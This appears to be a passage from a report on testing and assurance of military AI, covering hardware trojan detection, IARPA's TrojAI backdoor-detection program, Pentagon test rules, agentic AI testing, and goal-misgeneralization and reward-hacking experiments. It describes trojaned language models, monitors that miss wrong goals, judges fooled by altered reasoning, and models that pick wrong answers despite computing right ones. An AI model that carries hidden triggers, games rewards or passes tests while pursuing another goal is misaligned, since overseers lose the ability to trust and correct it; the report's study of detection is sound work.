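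A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs may not remove the need for rules, because it can miss goal misgeneralization even though that failure appears when conditions change. In training, the hunting drone's camera often showed empty sky when it faced away from the attackers, but never for a whole hour. A monitor that checks images one at a time would have no basis for flagging that hour. The method in the 2023 paper also needs a true value, such as the measured distance to the centerline, to calculate the network's error, and a drone's goal has no such value. Asaadi and colleagues name reward hacking as a risk of training by reward, and leave applying their method to systems trained this way for future research.

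Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) also raises the question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They probably can for a runway, where the monitor has to check position. But a monitor that judged whether a drone was serving the convoy's interests might need to be as complicated as the drone's own network.

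### What reached practice, and what came next

Both programs left tools and further research, but their published accounts mention no weapon that entered service with their methods. The XAI teams collected their code and papers in a public toolkit. The operational test office (DOT&E) posted a summary of the program, *XAI* (2022), which shows interest but not that its testers used the techniques. Work on runtime monitors continued in aviation. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann at NASA compared their analysis with European guidelines for machine learning in aircraft. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines uncertainty estimates with outlier detection for landing.

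DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes AIQ, one of the agency's newer programs, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, when it will do it and why. DARPA acknowledges in its call for proposals that methods for giving such guarantees "do not currently exist". In December 2025, the software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* that it had a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework for the program. AIQ could greatly improve estimates of capability, but its stated goal, as reposted in HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, is to assess capabilities "without access to internals". It would therefore have the limits of any purely behavioral test.

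DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* describes SABER, a program that aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. The threats it covers include poisoned training data, physical patches that fool a camera, and model theft. DARPA's call for the program ties this work to operational testing, where it could fill a gap, since the program's manager told DARPA in 2025 that no well-developed capability existed for finding such vulnerabilities in fielded systems. However, the team will look for ways an enemy can make a system fail, and the hunting drone could abandon the trucks without enemy interference.

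Turek's slides outline an idea that comes closer to testing a system's objectives. Evaluators would give the same difficult scenarios to an AI system and a group of reference decision-makers, then score how closely the patterns of their choices match. This could expose a system that weighs lives or risks very differently from the people it is meant to assist, even where no single answer is correct. Like AIQ, it would rely on behavior alone. AI Forge, a joint program with the National Science Foundation, returns to studying the inside of the model. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* lists its three challenges as interpretability, control and resistance to attack.

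## Searching chips and trained networks for hidden malicious functions

Security specialists already look for parts that pass every functional test but serve someone else's purpose. Their work is the closest thing in weapons assurance to a search for a hidden goal.

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a small circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a particular number arriving at an input. The payload is the malicious function it activates, such as leaking an encryption key, giving an ordinary program full control of the processor, or disabling the chip. Until the trigger fires, the chip meets its specification.

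Functional testers feed inputs into a chip and check the outputs, so they find the trojan only if they happen to supply the trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are

$$2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$$

numbers to try, and a tester who tries a billion every second will need about 585 years to get through them all. An attacker can make the search longer still by requiring several numbers in the right order.

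Attackers have an opportunity to insert trojans because most companies that design chips no longer manufacture them. They send a digital layout to an outside factory, called a foundry. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single foundry employee with access to the files could alter the layout, and so could someone who intercepted it on the way. The Pentagon has little power over this arrangement. It buys a very small share of the world's chips, and offshore foundries make most of the chips in its systems, according to DARPA's program summary *IRIS*.

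### Vetting, measuring and imaging

A buyer can choose to use only government-vetted suppliers. This makes tampering less likely, but it doesn't establish whether a particular chip has been altered, and it limits the buyer to what those suppliers can make. Whichever foundry the buyer uses, Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticated design files, strict access controls and traceable logs of every change.

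Testers can also measure side channels, which are physical effects of a chip's operation such as its power use and the time signals take to cross it. A trojan's extra circuitry can change both, even while the trojan is dormant. University of Florida's *Hardware Trojan Detection and Prevention* explains that testers compare these measurements with a "golden" model or a chip known to be free of trojans. However, ordinary chips vary slightly, which can hide a very small trojan. And if someone altered the layout before production, every chip in the batch has the trojan, so none can serve as a clean comparison.

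Imaging avoids that problem by comparing the chip with its design. Specialists grind and etch the chip down to the layer they want, photograph it with a scanning electron microscope, and check the pictures against the layout. This destroys the chip, so they can inspect only a sample and must assume the rest of the batch is the same. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but reaching the necessary resolution has so far required a particle accelerator.

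### What TRUST, IRIS and SHIELD achieved

DARPA's *TRUST* describes a program for inspecting military chips that were designed and made under untrusted conditions. DARPA acknowledged that the United States had no comprehensive program to certify that the chips in its weapons were free of malicious circuits. It decided to score inspection methods by how often they detected a change and how often they rejected a good chip. Any change to the chip counted, so inspectors did not need to know what a malicious circuit would look like. Over three one-year phases, teams had to examine more transistors in less time, with higher detection rates and fewer false alarms.

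IRIS dealt with chips whose buyers had only limited specifications. Researchers tried to determine a chip's functions without destroying it, and to judge the reliability of a whole type from a few samples. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reports that a University of Southern California institute would build about ten test designs for IRIS, using results and infrastructure from TRUST. DARPA's summaries of the two programs give no detection rates, so it is hard to tell how well the methods worked.

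SHIELD produced a working device for detecting counterfeit chips, such as discarded ones that criminals alter and resell. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes a "dielet", a tag 0.1 millimeters square that sits inside a chip's packaging. It holds an encryption engine and unpowered sensors that register attempts to remove or image it. An inspector's probe powers the tag and connects it to a server that confirms where the chip came from. SRI International embedded a dielet in the package of a commercial chip and authenticated it. A DARPA official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the tag cost less than a penny, while existing security devices started at 25 cents. But the tag proves only a chip's origin, so a genuine chip would pass even if its own foundry had added a trojan.

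### A blind search across four generations of chips

Better evidence on detection comes from a contest that Endres Puschner and colleagues published in 2023, in which a "red team" made alterations and a "blue team" looked for them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes their method. They had four finished chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer manufacturing generations (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). Since nobody could add trojans to a finished chip, the chips' designer altered the design files instead, creating 40 small differences between the files and the chips. The blue team didn't know what the differences were or where to look.

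The researchers took several thousand images and compared more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that carry out logical operations. They found 37 of the 40 alterations, missing three on the 28-nanometer chip, and raised about 500 false alarms. Only about 7 percent of the alarms were real, but an analyst can check the flagged cells by hand, which would be impossible for all 1.5 million.

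In 24 of the 40 alterations, the designer had swapped one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, reanalyzed these swaps with a new method. It compares the positions of vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averages over many copies of each cell to reduce noise.

| Chip | Puschner: found / missed | Puschner: false alarms | Dorschel: found / missed | Dorschel: false alarms |
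|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 / 0 | 136 | 6 / 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 / 0 | 6 | 6 / 0 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 / 0 | 11 | 6 / 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 / 3 | 343 | 6 / 0 | 91 |

The new method found every swap, but on the 65-nanometer chip it misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues claim fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but by their figures the number fell on only two. They also used a published data set instead of running a new blind search, so their perfect score is weaker evidence than the original 37 out of 40.

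Contrary to what Puschner's team had hoped, the reanalysis suggests that cleaner images alone will not solve the problem on the smallest chip, because some cells with different functions have identical via patterns. The 28-nanometer cell library has five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries have one each, and the 65-nanometer library has none. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Dorschel and colleagues showed in a simulated design that a few swaps between such cells could disable a processor's privilege checks. More expensive imaging may distinguish the cells in some of these pairs.

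A cheaper remedy is to design the chip so that an inspector can check it. When the researchers barred the nine cell types involved from a 28-nanometer design, its area grew by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

All of this depends on a trustworthy design, which Dorschel and colleagues state as an assumption. If a dishonest engineer puts the trojan into the design, the finished chip will match its plans, so comparing the two won't reveal the trojan.

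### From chips to trained networks

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI program in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes a detector's task as estimating whether someone had planted a trojan in a finished model, usually without access to the model's training data.

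The evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, agents trained by reward in simulated worlds, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on models the teams had never seen.

The two approaches that worked best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, a detector looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the network, usually after training on examples of clean and trojaned models. This is fast, but it works less well on large models, where a trojan changes the overall statistics very little. In trigger inversion, the detector works backward from the result. For each answer an image classifier can give, it searches for a small change that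 would push many different pictures toward that answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the program's most successful method.

The evaluators scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 language-model round, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0 on 12 models, which are too few to establish a detector's error rate. The triggers in that round worked more than 95 percent of the time. On a set of models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker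 triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. It is therefore unclear how much a weak trigger helps an attacker.

In the final report, Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models than those perfect scores suggest. An attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete against such attacks. Detectors built for images often failed on language, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining one team's own, though the gains did not always carry over to other unseen models. Removing a trojan without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. Retraining or pruning can weaken the trojan, but defenders cannot be sure they have removed all of it.

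The program also found "natural trojans", which it had not been looking for. These are triggers that nobody planted but that some clean models react to. They can arise when a network learns a spurious cue, such as the grass in most pictures of cows. They caused many false alarms, which is a nuisance for anyone looking for deliberate tampering. But they are encouraging for detecting misalignment, because they show that a search for sabotage can also find a fault that arose by accident in training.

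The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, calls it "intractable to test against all possible triggers". Exhaustive testing is even less feasible than for the chip, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-word phrases. The committee recommends making trojans hard to plant, chiefly through strong cyber defenses, and using red teams to look for likely attacks. For attacks that degrade overall performance, it also suggests monitoring the system while it runs. Testers would set off a simulated backdoor and check whether the monitor detected it. Such a monitor could easily miss a trojan that fires once in a thousand missions and leaves average performance almost unchanged.

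### The missing reference

Chip inspectors can compare a chip with a trusted design and treat any difference as suspicious. No equivalent document specifies what each number in a correctly trained network should be. Engineers can record a digital fingerprint of the network when training ends and check that the delivered copy matches it. This check would reveal later tampering, but the convoy drone that learned to hunt attackers instead of guarding trucks would pass, because nobody altered its network after training.

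Engineers could train a second network as a reference, but they would have to compare the two networks' behavior, because the numbers inside them can differ greatly even when both behave well. If one drone stayed with the trucks when the sky emptied and the other flew off, the engineers would learn that the training had not determined the goal. They would learn much less if the drones behaved alike, since both would have had the same training and could have learned to hunt.

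TrojAI researchers found a partial substitute for a reference. They trained several "student" models to imitate a suspect model, then looked for statistical differences between the students and the original. These differences tended to appear when the original had a trojan. A student trained only on ordinary inputs may never learn the response to a secret trigger. But the hunting drone's goal affects how it flies in every ordinary fight, so a student would probably learn the goal along with the skill.

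Weight analysis has a similar difficulty. Its detectors were trained on models that the evaluators had built themselves and so knew to be clean or trojaned. To train such a detector to recognize accidental wrong goals, engineers would need networks known to have the intended goal, and they have no established way to certify that a network has it.

Investigators looking for a trojan can also narrow their search to the parts an attacker would likely target and the moments when a file changed hands. They can't do this with the hunting drone, because no intruder tampered with it. A trojan is usually an addition that the chip doesn't need to do its job, but whatever makes the drone leave the convoy may be the same thing that makes it fight well.

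### What still transfers

Provenance records are useful in both cases, but finding a wrong goal takes more than a record of who handled the file. The records should also cover the training data, the reward, the simulated missions and every version of the network. An inspector who read the convoy drone's record would see that every run lasted ten minutes and had attackers throughout, and could ask what the drone does when there are none. The inspector would need no special access to the network's internal workings, but the buyer would have to obtain the record, and someone would have to notice what the training left out.

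Adversarial testing can also be adapted to the drone. In trigger inversion, the tester specifies a bad result and software searches for the conditions that produce it. Engineers could do the same in simulation by searching for escort missions in which the drone strays more than a kilometer from the lead truck. They would not have to guess that quiet skies were the cause. The search would take much more computation than looking for a patch on an image, since it would have to cover whole missions and their timing. Like a runtime monitor, it would catch only the kinds of harm the engineers had specified.

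The chip and TrojAI studies could report error rates because someone had planted faults and knew where they were. A program office could plant wrong goals in the same way. It could train some drones to hunt, mix them with others trained on longer missions that include quiet periods, and see which ones its testers rejected. The results would apply mainly to wrong goals like the planted ones. Puschner's blue team, for example, found nearly all the alterations it faced, but none of the swaps had used the look-alike cells that a well-informed attacker would choose.

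## What operational testing can observe

Developers and program offices want their weapon to pass, so the Pentagon gives the decisive trials to people who did not build or buy it. Each military service has an operational test agency, and the Pentagon's operational test office oversees testing for the larger programs. Congress created that office in 1983 (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), it did so after concerns that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed.

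The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules. Testers must try a version of the weapon that represents what troops will receive. Trained operators use it in realistic conditions, against the kinds of threat it will probably meet. The testers judge its effectiveness (whether a unit can accomplish its mission with it), suitability (whether the unit can operate and maintain it in the field) and survivability (whether it can withstand attack, including cyberattack).

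An operational test of the convoy drone might send soldiers down a real road for four hours while an opposing team attacks them. The opposing team can wait, send scouts or break off early, as a real enemy would. The hunting drone could leave the trucks during the first long lull, even though nobody had thought to test for that. Crews escorted by the drone that spares enemy scouts might notice that attackers always seem to know where the convoy is.

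However, flying hours on a test range are expensive, so a planner who needs many interceptions to estimate a hit rate has a reason to schedule attacks back to back. The trial would then resemble the ten-minute simulated runs on which the drone trained, and the hunting drone would pass.

Human caution can also limit the evidence a test produces. DARPA's autonomous dogfighting software beat a human pilot in simulation, and DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of CNAS says that many of the novel behaviors that looked exciting in simulation led the pilots to shut the software off and end the test. Their caution was reasonable, but a test that ends at the first strange maneuver doesn't show whether the maneuver was a clever tactic or the start of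 unwanted behavior.

### The manual for AI-enabled weapons

In December 2024 the Department of Defense's operational test office issued rules specifically for AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Most of them concern performance, but several could also help testers detect that a system has the wrong goal.

Testers must hold back a set of data that the developers never see and that shares no example with the training data. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and allow for erroneous inputs. Withholding the data stops developers from tuning the system to the test. It helps detect a wrong goal only if the intended and learned objectives call for different actions in some of the unfamiliar cases. The stated reason for including unfamiliar cases is to show that a system is robust to changing operational and environmental conditions, so testers may well add fog, dust or a new type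 of attacker. The hunting drone would attack the new type just as a drone guarding the convoy would. A test with no attackers in the sky would reveal the hunting drone's goal, but it looks too easy to be worth running.

The manual also lists combinatorial testing, in which testers choose the factors that might matter and cover combinations of their settings. Suppose the factors are weather, time of day, mission length and number of attackers, with three settings each. Testing every combination takes $3^4 = 81$ missions, but nine well-chosen missions cover every pair of settings. Even all 81 missions will fail to detect the hunting drone if the numbers of attackers tested are 5, 10 and 20 and attacks continue throughout. Replacing one of those numbers with 0 ensures that even the set of nine includes a long mission with no attackers.

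Testers must document unexpected or emergent behavior, meaning behavior that nobody explicitly programmed and that arises from the interaction of simpler components. They also record problems to help plan later tests. If the hunting drone flew off once, there would be a record of it, and testers could repeat the mission with longer lulls. But the rule gives them no guidance on where to look for such behavior.

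Testers come closest to measuring goal failure when they count how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. They first have to decide what a task is. When the hunting drone shoots down a hostile aircraft 20 kilometers from the trucks, a scorer who looks at one engagement at a time will record a correct interception, while one who looks at the whole mission will record an abandoned convoy. The drone that spares scouts may perform no unintended task, because its fault is a failure to act.

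A count of zero also means less than it seems to. If testers see no unintended tasks in 60 independent missions, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of missions with one is still

$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%,$$

or about one mission in 20. That limit holds only for missions like the ones they flew.

Testers also have to assess how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected limits. This provision is less obvious but may be more useful. Before each phase of a mission, soldiers could write down what they expect the drone to do next. A run of failed predictions in quiet periods would show that the drone was not doing the job the soldiers thought it had, even if testers had no list of possible wrong goals.

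The manual's rules on access could help even more. Program managers must make sure that testers can examine the training data and the trained models. Test organizations also help to write contracts that obtain each model's architecture, trained parameters and training methods. Testers would therefore have the network itself and much of the training record that could expose the hunting drone. However, the stated purpose of this access is to check the developer's performance results, and the list of materials doesn't include the reward.

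Planners must also consider that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. The manual also describes differential testing, in which testers take disagreement between similar systems as a sign of a fault. Testers could cite both provisions when asking for several separately trained convoy drones to compare on long, quiet missions.

### The systems the manual leaves out

The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, because test procedures are most mature there. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore cover a network that identifies aircraft in the convoy drone's camera images, but not the reward-trained network that decides where to fly or a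 language model that plans the defense.

Supervised networks can also learn the wrong thing, as the X-ray classifiers did when they relied on a hospital tag. But the boat that circled for points and the agent that hoarded shields were trained by reinforcement learning. The exclusion therefore leaves out the systems for which a count of unintended tasks would be most useful.

Excluded systems must still go through operational testing because the general instruction applies to them. Testers may use the manual's methods but are not required to, so a contractor for such a system can decline to hand over a reward function without violating the manual.

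The exclusion still appears to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and lists no change to the general instruction since December 2024. This is weak evidence, because the Pentagon could revise the manual without changing the instruction, but there is no sign of a revised manual either.

### Eight assumptions, and an objective that moves

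In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods are enough to test agents like these rigorously.

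They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They arrived at eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken:

| What testers assume | Why an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behavior into classes and sample each class | The agent constructs new actions as it works |
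| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | The set can grow after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can alter behavior while the software stays the same |
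| The objective stays fixed | The agent sets subgoals and reorders priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict the behavior of the whole | Agents respond to each other's unpredictable outputs |
| A human can supervise and intervene in time | The agent may be too opaque, too changeable or too fast |

According to Richard and colleagues, the weak part of the assurance case is the link between the evidence and the claim. Even a well-run test with an accurate result may not justify a conclusion about the agent in the field.

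The assumption that the objective stays fixed matters most for misalignment. Testers choose an objective when they design the test and judge behavior against it. But an agent has to break a broad objective into smaller ones and revise them as events unfold, which is part of what makes it useful. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that coordinates a campaign across several levels of command and reorders its priorities. It may have done so because it received new intelligence or because it misread what the commander wanted, and its output looks the same in both cases. Lower-level units then get new tasks, and the commander can't tell which assumptions lie behind them. Richard and colleagues found no established criterion for distinguishing useful adaptation from goal drift. Researchers have proposed several measures, but these are still early and non-standard.

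Drift is a different fault from the hunting drone's. The drone's goal was already wrong when training ended, and it never changes. One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as testers certified it, replay a sample of live missions through the copy, and see whether the two behave differently. That could reveal an agent whose accumulated memories had changed its behavior. The comparison would show no difference for the hunting drone, because both copies would fly off.

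Engineers can also replay a decision with one item in the agent's memory changed. If a planning agent still reorders its priorities after engineers remove a new intelligence report, the report was probably not the reason. But a replay can reproduce only what the engineers recorded, and Richard and colleagues note that developers rarely record where each item in an agent's memory came from.

They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think narrower claims are still possible if the methods mature:

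- The agent is fit for one limited role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds their vehicles can handle. War is harder to describe in advance, partly because the enemy is trying to upset the description.
- Evaluators can recognize a bad plan from its steps, even when the final result looks acceptable. Language models can help to read the long records, but they are easy to mislead. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.
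- Software checks high-consequence actions against written rules and blocks violations before they happen.
- Testers know how much the agent's behavior varies when they repeat the same task, so they can recognize a change larger than the usual variation.

None of these is a claim about the agent's goal. A limited role reduces the damage a wrong goal can do, and a rule can block the harms its writers anticipated. An examiner who reads every step has a real chance of noticing a wrong goal if it affected a step during the test. Measuring variation helps least, because an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal would show little variation and so get an excellent result.

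Richard and colleagues also want test evidence to expire after a set time or event, and they want a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. They inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no tests themselves. Classified programs may already have dealt with some of these weaknesses.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives a lower count of 94 employees. The office lost its contractor support within seven days. By early 2026 it had recovered to 45 civilian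 posts.

Hegseth's memo cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he gave a broader rationale for his changes to weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The argument has some force, because troops who wait years for a better weapon have to fight with a worse one. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

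In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. The testing office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the programs it dropped had finished testing or ended for other reasons, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had to take on more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know. A halt to one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but identified no weapon that had done so.

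Two details are especially relevant to AI. Military Times reported that the reorganization abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route that skips many of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing.

The office's last two directors responded to the cuts in September 2025 in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025). Douglas Schmidt had approved the AI manual. The two men put the loss at 80 percent of the office's resources. They favor more automated testing, but warn that cutting experienced testers before reliable tools exist could leave the Pentagon with neither. They also argue that the cuts could slow the adoption of new weapons, because commanders hesitate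 to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. Both are obviously attached to the office they ran, but GAO's later findings support their concern about lost expertise.

The dangers Schmidt and Guertin describe are mostly capability failures, such as a drone that cannot connect to a network or an AI system that gives confident but wrong answers. More testers would help find these failures. To find the hunting drone's problem, testers would also need time to read its training records and permission to use range hours on missions in which nothing happens.

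## Goals that come apart between the test range and combat

Testers can't reproduce a war, even with unlimited range hours. Safety officers decide where weapons may point and stop any run that puts people at risk. Targets are expensive, so there are few, often of one or two types, and the test team knows roughly where they will appear. The opposing team may improvise, but it follows a script or stays within agreed limits. Controllers keep civilian aircraft out of the airspace. Jamming can disrupt phones and navigation far beyond the range, so testers often have to use low power or simulate it, for instance by cutting a drone's radio link in software.

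Such limits can make different goals produce the same behavior. In cleared airspace, any unfamiliar aircraft near the convoy is an attacker, so a drone that shoots at attackers earns the same score as one that shoots at anything unfamiliar. On a real road, the second drone would also shoot at a news helicopter. Testing on the range doesn't give a drone the wrong goal unless engineers also train it there. But if the training simulator left out civilian aircraft too, nothing before combat will have shown which goal the drone learned.

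The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that when testers can't see inside a component, they don't know how it will perform in scenarios they haven't tested. According to the National Academies, AI models can't reliably detect inputs unlike their training data, so the drone probably won't warn anyone that it has entered such a scenario. An enemy also has strong reason to look for the conditions that testers left out. CNAS thinks war is especially likely to reveal hidden misalignment, partly because the enemy is trying to disrupt the system.

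### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all of these levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

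The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had been varied enough to make it a good player, but in all of them going right also led to the coin.

To see how much the coin had to be separated from the end of the level, they trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin's position was random. They counted a goal failure when an agent missed the coin but reached the end, and separately counted agents that died or got stuck. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced goal failures, and randomizing it in more levels reduced them further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level, the agent still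 learned to collect coins anywhere.

However, a weapons program can't adopt 2 percent as a rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

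In another of their games, an agent pursued the wrong goal even though it met no unfamiliar objects. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. A tester who checked only for new kinds of object would have missed the change.

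It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal a system has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the part of the network that estimated future reward, which engineers use to guide training, gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall. A coin's presence made no discernible difference to those values. An examiner who studied only this part of the network would have noticed that the coin didn't matter but wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

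### Later experiments on learned goals

If testers could predict which wrong goal a system is likely to learn, they would know what to test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, some on one object and others on one and then another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. By giving each object a single score, they could predict which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back.

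Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it followed color and chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Testers therefore can't assume that one kind of cue will always have more influence.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If a contractor retrains an aircraft-hunting drone to escort trucks, the drone may keep some of its preference for hunting. The buyer would need the record of both stages to suspect this. Brown and Young also built a mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A similar model for weapons could give testers a list of wrong goals to look for, but so far the method has worked only on shapes in mazes.

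Language models can fail in the same way as the CoinRun agent. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained models by reward on multiple-choice versions of school math problems. For some models the right answer was always option A, while others saw the same questions with the options shuffled. On 135 new questions with shuffled options, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 67 percent right after the shuffled training. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, about the same as guessing.

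Some of the models worked out the correct number in writing and then chose A anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a second language model acting as judge found this in 66 percent of answers, but a simple check of the last number in the reasoning found it in only 19 percent, so the true rate is uncertain. A tester who read the reasoning as well as the answers could still see that these models chose wrong answers despite being able to do the math.

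Retraining on shuffled questions only partly fixed some models. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84 percent of the time on 50 questions from other subjects. If a contractor retrains a weapon after a failed trial, the weapon could likewise perform well when testers repeat the trial but keep its old behavior elsewhere.

The larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut, but size didn't reliably protect against it, as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 82 to 31 percent. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones. Mishra and colleagues also created the coincidence deliberately, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces one.

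People who label training data can unknowingly produce labels that fit two different goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The system might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what a human engineer would say about it. These predictions differ when the code is written to fool the engineer. Similarly, a network trained on analysts' labels might learn to find tanks or to find whatever an analyst would call a tank. Good decoys would reveal which it had learned, if testers score the network against what they actually put on the range.

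Leading models can also pass a test by accident. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments with text versions of small safety puzzles, using a hidden score to measure whether a model behaved safely. In a puzzle about allowing interruption, high safety scores came from models misunderstanding the puzzle. If a weapon passes for a similar reason, an upgrade that improves its understanding could make it less safe, so testers should repeat the trial afterward.

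### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI pilots built by eight companies flew simulated F-16s. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. Heron had trained it with deep reinforcement learning, according to The Next Web (2020).

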